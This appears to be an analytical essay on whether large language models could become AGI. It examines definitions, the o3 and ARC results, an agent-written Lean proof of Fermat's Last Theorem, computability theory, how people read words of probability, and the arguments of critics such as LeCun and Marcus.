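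The last system is a hybrid in which an LLM turns a request into a goal and a separately trained world model predicts the effects of various actions. A planner uses those predictions to choose a plan, which the LLM then puts into words. Few people would call the whole system an LLM. But if the LLM only calls the world model when needed, as it might call a calculator, the system looks a lot like an agent with an unusually powerful tool. It makes more sense to stop calling the system an LLM once the other parts are making the decisions.

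### Four meanings of "evolve into"

Even people who agree on what an LLM is can mean four different things when they say that LLMs will evolve into AGI.

| Meaning | What would have to happen | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| More scaling only | Developers use the same training method with more computing power, data or parameters | Sufficiency |
| Extension by known methods | Developers also add techniques that already exist, such as reinforcement learning, tools and external memory | Sufficiency |
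| Use as a component | The LLM becomes one part of a system that also needs something fundamentally new | Component |
| Succession | LLMs help researchers invent a different system, which becomes AGI and may contain no LLM | Neither |

The sufficiency claim is that LLMs, improved by known methods, will reach AGI without a new fundamental idea. The claim would be true if either of the first two routes led to AGI, so showing that scaling alone falls short does not refute it.

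The component claim is that LLMs will be one part of an AGI that also needs something else. It requires less of LLMs than the sufficiency claim does, but it doesn't follow from that claim, because it is true only if LLMs alone are not enough. Someone who says only that "LLMs will be part of AGI" could hold either view.

Succession, in which LLMs help researchers find the design that replaces them, is easy to overlook. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI predicted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that such models would soon speed up AI research. If they sped it up enough, researchers might find a quite different design that works better. If that design became AGI, LLMs would have led to it, even though the people who called them the wrong design were right.

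What counts as "known" depends on the date. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and Brown and colleagues suggested it for language models in 2020, but OpenAI didn't show how far it could take an LLM's reasoning until o1 in 2024. Someone who made the sufficiency claim in 2020 could argue either way about whether that required a new fundamental idea. By December 2026 the method is plainly known, so the same claim is easier to satisfy than it was in 2020.

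Many sceptics dispute the claim in the first row of the table. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need". Chollet's August 2024 keynote is online as *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. Others go further. According to Kim (2025), in *Why LLMs will never get us to AGI*, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun also dismisses synthetic data, human feedback after training and new variations on reinforcement learning. He therefore rejects the whole sufficiency claim, and widening the definition of an LLM to include o1 would not change his mind. His company, AMI, is building world models instead.

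Speakers and their listeners often run these claims together. A summary of a 2024 interview, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, describes Chollet as doubting that "LLM-based/LLM-only/Scaling-driven" approaches would master his first ARC test, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Those slashes join three different predictions. GPT-4o, an LLM without the new reasoning training, scored 5% on the test. But the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% with the same model, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* recounts, by having it write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and using an ordinary program to check them against the examples. The LLM alone did badly, and an LLM-based system did far better. (ARC Prize also points out that brute force with no AI at all can solve at least half of the puzzles, so 43% was no proof of deep reasoning.)

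### Was o3 "just an LLM"?

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished ARC puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet had argued four months earlier that LLMs could not scale to AGI, and his case looked much weaker if o3 was an LLM.

Chollet thought OpenAI's o3 was more than an LLM. In the ARC Prize post, he compared an ordinary LLM to a store of small programs absorbed from human text. A prompt retrieves and runs one, but the model can't combine several into a new program for an unfamiliar problem. He suggested that o3 overcame this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, presumably with a second model judging which looked promising. That would make o3 a search system guided by an LLM, somewhat like the game-playing program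 AlphaZero. He concluded that "architecture is everything", but also wrote that anyone outside OpenAI could only speculate about how o3 worked.

OpenAI introduced o1 as "a new large language model", and its researcher Nat McAleese also described o3 as one. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes posts in which McAleese called o1 "just an LLM trained with RL" (reinforcement learning) and attributed o3 to more of that training.

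Lambert had also suspected search when o1 came out, and the cost of the larger o3 run seemed to support that. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, the roughly $5,000 spent on each puzzle would buy about 80 million tokens, far more than a model could write in one answer. But o3 had produced 1,024 answers per puzzle, so each would average about 78,000 tokens, which a single model could plausibly write from start to finish. A simple program could then pick the most common answer.

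ARC Prize's token counts support this reading. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles and the smaller run used 33.5 million, but both used about 56,000 per sample. On a separate set of 400 public puzzles, the larger run's samples were shorter. The larger run used its extra computing power to make more attempts, not to search more deeply within each one. This doesn't rule out a hidden search procedure, but it removes the main reason to suspect one.

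OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) provides more evidence. To compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi around a further-trained o1. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups to choose the 50 submissions the rules allowed. It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. An o3 model later scored 395.64 on the same problems without this grouping and ranking procedure, when about 360 was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI sampled about a thousand o3 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation.

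During training, o3 learned to check its work by writing a slow but reliable program and comparing the results with those of a faster one. Engineers had built checking into the software around o1, but with o3 the network largely took it over. If we classified systems by which parts sit outside the network, o1 with its surrounding software would be a hybrid and o3 would be an LLM, even though they do some of the same work.

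Chollet had also written that o3 relied on chains of reasoning labelled by human experts. A month later, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without such labels, and ARC Prize's *R1-Zero R1 Results Analysis* called it a prototype for scaling with "zero human bottlenecks". McAleese and Lambert have the better case on how such models work.

However, Chollet's narrower claim held up well. He had written that training a bigger model on more data, as developers did from 2019 to 2023, was not enough, and nothing about o3 contradicts that. OpenAI did use scaling to build o3, but it scaled a kind of training that GPT-4 had not had. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* finds that OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much computing power as o1, most likely counting only the reasoning stage. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also locates the main innovation of reasoning models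 in their training, so "architecture" was probably the wrong word. The o3 result is evidence that known methods can extend language models, but little evidence that the older approach would be enough.

OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* confirms that the o3 OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 41% and 53% according to The Decoder.

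### Dozens of agents and a proof checker

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents followed a simplified version of the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995, and spelled out every step in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. This took eleven days, 13 million lines of code and about six billion tokens. Does the proof count as the work of an LLM?

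Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* shows what each part of the system contributed. The agents wrote the mathematics, all running on one general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Lean checked their proofs. A platform called Prove2Me mapped which theorems depended on which, and the agents used the map to decide what to prove next. Prove2Me also stored a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse earlier results. Humans occasionally commented on priorities but, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, wrote no mathematics and no code beyond a one-line statement of the goal.

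In earlier attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to the Prove2Me platform. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the final proof also reused some material from the failed attempts, but it is good evidence that the model could not keep such a large project in order unaided.

Shanahan's definition would exclude this system, and by Marcus's standard it is neurosymbolic on two counts, because it used both Lean and a version of Claude Code. In everyday usage, it is a group of LLMs with good tools. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly call Prove2Me a workaround for the models' missing long-term memory, but the platform didn't supply the mathematical ideas.

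The project illustrates "evolve" in the sense of extending a model by known methods. Prove2Me was new software, but proof checkers and databases are old technology, and the system didn't rest on a new principle of intelligence or use a separately trained world model. The extension helped the model overcome a real weakness, but in a field where a program can check every step, which isn't possible in most work.

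### Unfalsifiable or trivial?

Sceptics complain that optimists can't be proved wrong, because whenever language models reach a limit, developers add something and still call the result a language model. Almost any AGI would have to use language, so it would probably contain something like an LLM. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 and most of its thinking happens in a world model of the kind LeCun wants, with a language model attached to talk to users. Someone who counts every LLM-based system as an LLM could wrongly claim that this proved the optimists right.

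The complaint is fair against anyone who leaves the definition open, but it is less fair as an account of what happened with o3, because nobody had to stretch the term "large language model" afterwards to rescue a prediction. OpenAI called o1 a large language model on the day it announced it, three months before the ARC result gave anyone a reason to argue about the label. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) used the term in passing on o3's launch day.

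Optimists have the opposite complaint, that sceptics defend a claim nobody disputes. An LLM as Shanahan defines it can't be AGI, because it can't do anything until someone puts it in a larger program. (Shanahan was writing about whether such systems have beliefs, and wasn't making this argument.) Marcus's "pure LLM" has nearly the same problem. If adding ordinary code around a network means it is no longer a pure LLM, then ChatGPT never was one, and the claim that pure LLMs will not become AGI doesn't apply to the products companies build.

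Marcus has a good answer as far as the past is concerned. In 2020 people such as Branwen did expect scale to provide nearly everything AGI needed, so denying it was a substantial claim. Marcus has also argued for combining neural networks with symbols for 25 years, so he didn't invent his alternative after the fact. But his argument about Claude Code has a drawback he doesn't mention. If a few thousand lines of if-then rules and the ability to run code supply the symbolic ingredient, then developers already have it, and LLMs could need symbols and still reach AGI by known methods. His disagreement with the optimists would then rest on the further steps he thinks are necessary, such as reasoning with explicit knowledge and world models. Other critics wouldn't accept even the symbolic ingredient. Scientific American reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks adding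 hand-built symbolic parts is "probably a mistake".

The complaint about triviality has become the more serious of the two, because the leading companies stopped relying on prediction alone years ago. A sceptic making a claim about the systems of 2026 has to deny the sufficiency claim even with reasoning, tools and external memory included, as LeCun does. An optimist has to list the permitted methods and date that list. They could then disagree about something on which either could be wrong, such as whether a network trained by next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, with general-purpose tools and a searchable store of notes, will pass a named test of AGI by 2035.

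Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after a model's release, is the hardest thing to place on such a list. Most people would call it an extension if developers achieved it by running today's training methods more often, but it would look more like the missing ingredient in the component claim if it took a new kind of network. Ines and Tomas disagree on this point about their "new kind of memory", and they would need to agree on how to classify it before anyone builds it.

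## What "possible", "unlikely" and "impossible" commit a speaker to

People who agree on what AGI is, what counts as an LLM and which additions to allow can still give opposite answers to "Could LLMs become AGI?" because "could" covers at least four different claims. This table lists four, from weakest to strongest.

| Meaning of "could" | What someone would have to show to deny it |
|---|---|
| Theory allows it | Logic or computability theory rules it out |
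| It is feasible | It would take more energy, data or money than people can supply |
| It will probably happen at some time | People will probably never build it, even if they can |
| It will probably happen by a given date | It will probably come later, or never |

Anything that happens by 2035 also happens at some time, and nothing can happen unless it is feasible and theory allows it. A person's confidence can therefore stay the same or fall from one row of the table to the next, but it can't rise without contradiction. Suppose an engineer is certain that theory allows an LLM to become AGI, but gives a 70% chance that it is feasible, a 40% chance that it ever happens and a 10% chance that it happens by 2035. If asked whether an LLM can become AGI, she could honestly answer yes or no, depending on which claim she thought the question was about.

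Some things are possible in theory but unaffordable. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, cutting a model's loss to a tenth takes 10²⁰ times the computing power. If the first training run cost one dollar, the second would cost nearly a million times the world's annual economic output at the same prices. Another speaker may think that an LLM-based AGI is affordable but doubt that it will ever exist, because researchers might find a better design first. David Chalmers, writing about GPT-3 in 2020, expected human-level AGI eventually but not soon.

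A speaker who calls AGI "impossible" denies the claim in one of the top two rows, and so every claim below it. A speaker who calls it "unlikely" usually denies only the bottom one or two. Calling AGI impossible therefore requires a proof, or at least a hard limit, but reasons to expect slow progress are enough to call it unlikely by 2035.

### What computability theory can show

In the 1930s Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite list of rules. This machine, now called a Turing machine, can do any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can. A type of system is Turing-complete if, for every calculation a Turing machine can do, some system of that type can do it too.

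Nearly all LLMs use a network design called the transformer, and researchers have published many proofs that transformers are Turing-complete. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers that write out their reasoning and weigh earlier tokens smoothly, as real models do. If human thinking is a kind of computation, some transformer could in principle carry it out.

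That supports only the top row of the table. The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would ever find them or that anyone could afford to run the result. A home computer from 1985 would also be Turing-complete if it had unlimited memory, so it "could" become AGI in the same sense. Jiang and colleagues go a little further. Their proof concerns transformers that can apply what they learn to longer inputs, and they trained some on tasks that need complex arithmetic, though learning some arithmetic is far from general intelligence.

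Many of the proofs don't apply to a single model. Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers often let the model's text window, or the precision of its numbers, grow with the length of the problem. In effect, they use a bigger model for each longer problem, whereas a company deploys one fixed model. A fixed model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so other software has to choose which ones it sees, and what the whole system can compute depends on how that software works. If the software keeps replacing old text with summaries, the system's memory stays the same size however long the problem is. If it adds new tokens to the end of the text and slides the window along, the memory grows in proportion to the input. If it can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever network it uses, so the result doesn't show what the network itself can do.

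Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single fixed transformer can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length. One obstacle is rounding, because real networks store numbers to a limited number of digits. But even with unlimited precision, each token loses influence as the input grows. For a network with L layers and an input of n tokens, changing one token before the last shifts the output by at most

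C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C is a constant for that network. With three layers, going from a thousand tokens to a million makes this limit 250 times smaller. In a long sum, one changed digit still changes the answer, so beyond some length the network can't give the right answer with any fixed degree of confidence. Qiao and colleagues also prove that agents built from transformers, with a memory and simple tools, are Turing-complete. Whether "LLMs" are universal computers therefore depends on whether an agent counts as an LLM.

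Sceptics can't conclude much from the negative result, since it concerns inputs of unlimited length. People can't do arbitrarily long sums in their heads either, and no real computer is strictly Turing-complete, because every real computer has finite memory.

### Claims of impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the strongest denial, calling AGI "mathematically impossible". They argue that people, and the processes that produce intelligence, are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without computers. They reject arguments based on mathematical results about what neural networks can approximate and on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer could simulate any physical process, presumably including a brain. They also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence that AGI is possible,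 because they think contaminated training data and badly built tests have inflated the scores.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is convincing only if AGI would need a faithful model of human beings or of the world. People cope with an unpredictable world without such a model, and a machine might only need to cope as well as they do. If benchmarks are inflated, current AI is weaker than it looks, but that has no bearing on whether AGI is mathematically possible. Landgrebe and Smith also state their central conclusion in weaker terms, that the necessary models "are not and will not become achievable". Someone could accept this claim about feasibility without believing that AGI is mathematically impossible.

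Another attempt, the Ingenia Theorem of 2024, concerns learning from examples. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply to it, sets out the problem. A learner sees examples of situations and behaviour, and has to find a reasonably short program A that picks suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance would:

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

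Here s is a situation, B is the set of all behaviours, B_s is the set of suitable ones, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as the problem size n grows. The theorem is that this problem is intractable, which roughly means that the computing time needed grows impractically fast as n increases. From this, the paper concludes that nobody can create human-like AI by training it on examples.

But LLMs already beat chance easily. Almost any random string of words would be an unsuitable reply to a question, and LLMs usually give suitable ones. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers every possible pattern of behaviour, because the human pattern may be one of the easier ones to learn. Intractability also concerns how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so a problem can be intractable in general but feasible at the sizes people care about. Even if the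 proof is sound, it doesn't rule out a human-like LLM.

### How people read words of probability

Most experts say something milder than "impossible", but people can take the same milder word to mean very different odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for fellow CIA analysts, Sherman Kent recalls a March 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

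Kent proposed a scale with five steps, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events to which nobody could assign odds, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious". He also noticed that "could" sometimes describes only a capability. An analyst might write that the Soviets could develop a certain radar with no evidence that they were doing so.

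Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Unlikely" met this standard, but "could", "might" and "possibly" did not. The most common answer for all three was 50%, perhaps partly because of the method. Anyone who thought, as Kent did, that "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%.

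The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "unlikely" in its reports as a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, another could look up the IPCC's definitions, and two other groups saw a range of numbers beside each word.

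When the text gave no numbers, the median answer was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When it did, the medians were 24% and 17%. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%, meant less than 70%. The results for "unlikely" may exaggerate the confusion, because the team altered some sentences to include the word, and two of the three ended up with double negatives such as "unlikely that there has not been" warming.

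Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found similar results in a much larger follow-up, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. People in every sample took the terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words helped again. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, also tested adding numbers, with 924 people reading sentences from American intelligence reports. Readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by an average of 32% with words alone and 66% with numbers in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped much less, partly because only about half of the readers who had one clicked on it.

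In medicine, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies of how lay people understand such words. Official scales also differ, as Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, shows by comparing three of them. Together, these sources give "unlikely" a very wide range:

| Source | Meaning of "unlikely" |
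|---|---|
| Kent's advice to readers | About 25% |
| Wark's survey | Most often 20%, with about four in five answers between 10% and 30% |
| Budescu and colleagues | Median of 33% without numbers in the text, 24% with them |
| Wintle and colleagues | Mean of 29% in a sentence, 22% for the word by itself |
| Andreadis and colleagues | Mean of 18%, with individual answers from 0% to 85% |
| Official scales in Teigen's review | 0–33% (IPCC), 10–33% (European Food Safety Authority), 10–40% (NATO) |

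None of these studies asked AI researchers about AGI, but even experts in the same field can disagree about what such words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it as low as 8%. This may be because some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high. Similarly, an AI researcher who used to think AGI had almost no chance might describe a 10% chance in surprisingly strong words.

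Phrases that convey the same probability can also lead listeners to different conclusions. Teigen describes an experiment about a patient considering a new migraine treatment. When the treatment had "some possibility" of helping, nearly all participants recommended it. When it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only a third did, although people took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30–35%. Two AI researchers with the same estimate could sound like a believer and a sceptic because one says there is "some possibility" that LLMs will become AGI and the other says it is "quite uncertain".

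### Four reasons to hedge

Budescu and colleagues advise writers to separate doubt about whether an event will happen from vagueness about what the event is. If climate scientists call a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents very unlikely, readers may disagree about what "large" and "abrupt" mean as well as "very unlikely". Readers of "LLMs are unlikely to become AGI" may likewise disagree about both "unlikely" and "AGI". They also need to know why the speaker hedged to work out what would allow a plain answer.

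**Uncertainty about the facts.** Mike Knoop of ARC Prize wrote of GPT-6 Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". His foundation already has a definition of AGI, so more evidence would settle the matter. He should call Astra AGI if it learns unfamiliar real-world jobs as quickly as people do, and not if it clearly fails to.

Some claims about what LLMs can become hold only under a condition. When GPT-3's makers warned that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", the word "pure" restricted the warning to scaling that kind of prediction alone. A common conditional claim today is that LLMs will become AGI if someone solves continual learning. Kent admitted that analysts used strings of "ifs" to stay honest about questions they couldn't answer, and that this left readers to judge whether the conditions would be met.

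To get from a conditional statement to a forecast, one also needs the chance that the condition is met:

P(AGI) = P(solved) × P(AGI if solved) + P(not solved) × P(AGI if not solved)

Suppose two researchers both give LLMs a 60% chance of becoming AGI if someone solves continual learning by 2035, and a 5% chance otherwise. One thinks a solution by then is 80% likely and the other 20%. Their overall estimates are 49% and 16%, even though they would agree with each other's conditional statements.

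Rebecca Johnson objected to calling Astra AGI, arguing that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it against. More test results alone wouldn't remove this reason for hedging, but choosing a definition would. Astra would count as AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, but probably still not by the definition in OpenAI's charter.

**Caution about reputation.** Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, which would be true as long as one sensible person felt that way. Other people could check a plainer claim, such as "Astra is AGI by our charter's definition". He may have been protecting himself and OpenAI, unsure how to define AGI, or both, and the wording alone doesn't show which. A good test of this kind of hedge is whether the speaker would drop it in an anonymous answer. Teigen notes that weak wording can protect the speaker from blame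 but can also spare the listener's feelings, as when doctors tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is.

### Is hedging evasion?

The case against hedging is that many hedged statements can't turn out to be wrong. "LLMs could become AGI" is true if they do, and no number of years in which they don't would prove it false. "Probably not without something more" is nearly as safe, because a sceptic can count anything new in the successful system as the something more. Kent thought analysts looked for expressions that sounded meaningful but let them avoid responsibility. He complained about "apparently" and "suggests" because they leave out who finds the evidence convincing, and how convincing it is. A hedge can also make a speaker look wise whatever happens, since people remember the part of the statement that came true.

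A hedge may be the most exact thing a speaker can honestly say. Someone who puts the chance of AGI from LLMs at 25% and has to answer yes or no will presumably say no, and so will someone who puts it at one in a thousand, though the difference would matter a great deal to anyone making plans. Kent saw a similar problem with "unlikely", which sounds dismissive even when a 30% chance of something important deserves serious attention. He also accepted that analysts sometimes have no basis for odds, and thought they should then say only that the event is possible. Budescu and colleagues apply the same principle to numbers, arguing that a statement should be as precise as the evidence for it. A forecast of 23.7% for AGI by 2035 would be more misleading than "somewhere between 10% and 40%".

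Both sides are right about some hedges, depending on whether the speaker could have said more. "It could happen" is a fair summary from someone who has no idea of the odds, but evasive from someone who privately thinks the chance is 80%, even though it is true in both cases.

To make a hedged claim testable, the speaker must name the permitted methods, a test and a date, as with the sufficiency claim, and also give a probability. For example, "LLMs probably can't become AGI by themselves" might become "There is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, an agent built on a network trained only by next-token prediction and reinforcement learning will score at least 95% on the Remote Labor Index." The index isn't a complete test of AGI, so the new claim is narrower than the old one, but the result can now count against the speaker's forecast.

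One event still can't refute a probability between 0 and 100%, but the forecast can be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast that the agent will succeed scores 0.04 if it falls short and 0.64 if it succeeds, while a 70% forecast scores 0.49 or 0.09. A statement that the agent "could" succeed can't be scored. One result may be luck, so it takes many forecasts to show whether the events a person rates at 20% happen about a fifth of the time.

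Experts often resist giving numbers because they fear looking more scientific than they are. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, from 2004 to 2011, added figures such as "1/10" after phrases such as "very unlikely". The staff objected at first for this reason. According to the official who promoted the numbers, the staff got used to them, and their judgements received closer attention.

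## The argument that language models cannot get there alone

Four critics have done the most to shape the case against the sufficiency claim: the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, François Chollet of the ARC-AGI tests, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They disagree about what to build instead, but their arguments share a structure:

1. AGI requires certain abilities, such as predicting what an action will cause, learning on the job or coping with unfamiliar problems.
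2. LLMs lack at least one of these abilities.
3. Neither scaling nor any other known method will supply it.

If all three premises are true, LLMs can't become AGI without a fundamentally new idea. Failures of today's models support only the second premise, and critics often say much less about the third.

The four also differ in what they criticise and what they want AI to achieve.

| Critic | What he criticises | What he wants AI to reach |
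|---|---|---|
| LeCun | "Auto-regressive" LLMs, which produce one token after another | "Human-level AI", including the physical common sense of a child or a cat |
| Sutton | Networks that learn by imitating people; in 2026, mainly those that don't evaluate their own output | An agent that achieves goals by learning from its own experience |
| Chollet | Models improved by ever more training on text | A system that learns any human skill as efficiently as people do |
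| Marcus | "Pure" LLMs, without symbolic parts such as explicit rules | A system that reasons reliably in unfamiliar situations; he doubts that AGI is the right goal for now |

Whether AGI requires a given ability depends partly on the definition. Under OpenAI's charter, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work would count as AGI even if it had no physical common sense. LeCun and Sutton often use animals as their standard, and by that standard the same system would lack something that a cat has. The claim that AGI requires an ability is safest for abilities that most paid work plainly needs, such as learning on the job.

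### World models

LeCun (2024) argues in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, that most human and animal knowledge is not verbal, so a system that learns from text misses it. An LLM of the time learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. LeCun estimates that a child takes in about 50 times as much through its eyes in its first four years, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes. His estimate assumes about 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibres that each carry about 10 bytes a second.

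The comparison is weaker than it looks because much of what the eyes take in repeats from one moment to the next, whereas people have already condensed what they know into text. Children born blind also grow up intelligent with hardly any visual data.

LeCun thinks LLMs lack a world model that predicts the results of actions, and a planner that uses it. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the planner first sets the goal of getting to the airport, then of catching a taxi, and then of leaving the office and going down to the street. At each level of the plan, the world model predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, and the planner picks the one whose predicted result best meets its objective. LeCun would train the world model on video and have it predict only an abstract summary of what comes next, because nobody can predict every detail.

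In a debate reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argued against LeCun that simple training rules can produce complex abilities, as they did in evolution. He said that models had solved olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that studies of their internal circuits suggested they had learned to calculate without anyone programming them to. LeCun granted that LLMs have superhuman knowledge of text but maintained that they don't understand physical reality.

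GPT-6 Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games is more direct evidence, because players have to discover what their actions do. ARC Prize found that Astra described each unfamiliar game in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added rules for combat and a model of the moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. This fits LeCun's description of a world model, so LLM-based systems can now build one. But Astra did it for small games with fixed rules, and LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world.

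LeCun's best-known statement on the subject is weaker than the claims in his slides. In early 2025, he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI, as Barfield (2025) reports in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*. Someone who expects an LLM with better training, tools and memory to become AGI could agree with that. Barfield's article presents his statement as opposing the belief that AGI will emerge from "current machine-learning techniques", which include far more than scaling. LeCun does reject that broader belief, but he does so in his slides, where he writes that auto-regressive LLMs "can not approach human-level intelligence" and recommends abandoning generative models and most reinforcement learning.

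### Errors that compound

The slides also contain a mathematical argument that auto-regressive LLMs are "doomed". Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same at every token, errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this probability is about 37% for n = 100 tokens and about 0.004% for n = 1,000. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can reduce e but argued that it can't eliminate the problem. Cutting e to a tenth only allows answers about ten times as long before the probability falls to the same level.

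Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

If errors come in clusters instead, a model might misunderstand one task in a hundred and get every step of it wrong, but make no mistakes on the other 99. It would still get 1% of all steps wrong, but it would complete 99% of its 100-step tasks rather than 37%.

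Self-correction also improves the odds. If a model notices and repairs 90% of its errors, the chance of a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. A 1,000-step task still succeeds only 37% of the time, so imperfect correction delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. A reliable checker at the end can improve the odds further. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one right answer, which the checker can pick out.

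Several results from 2025 and 2026 don't fit the simple formula. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became more accurate, not less, as it learned to write much longer answers. Training presumably made each step more reliable, but the model also used some of the extra length to check its work. The agents that wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used about six billion tokens. If each token had carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of an error they could never repair, they would have had a 0.25% chance of finishing. They finished because Lean, the proof checker, rejected faulty steps and they could try again.

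Without a checker, errors do more damage. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), by a columnist who builds AI agents for companies, says that until 2025 models got lost if left alone for ten steps in a row, declared tasks finished without checking them, and forgot the middle of long jobs. Newer models still make similar mistakes. In Epoch AI's experiment, Astra set the output limit too low, didn't notice, and based a false conclusion on the result.

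LeCun wrote that compounding errors were "not fixable (without a major redesign)". R1 still produces one token at a time, so his claim was wrong unless reinforcement learning and outside checkers count as a major redesign.

He also said that auto-regressive LLMs were not good at mathematics, planning or using tools. Agents now routinely use tools. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra also solved two of 68 open problems with proofs checked in Lean, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes an interview in which LeCun described an LLM as a system with gigantic memory and retrieval that doesn't invent new solutions. But a model can't retrieve the proof of an open problem, because nobody has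 written one.

His complaint about factual errors has held up better. In one test, Astra gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, when it could have declined to answer. But Pixel Magazine reports a figure of 92% before Astra, so the rate can change.

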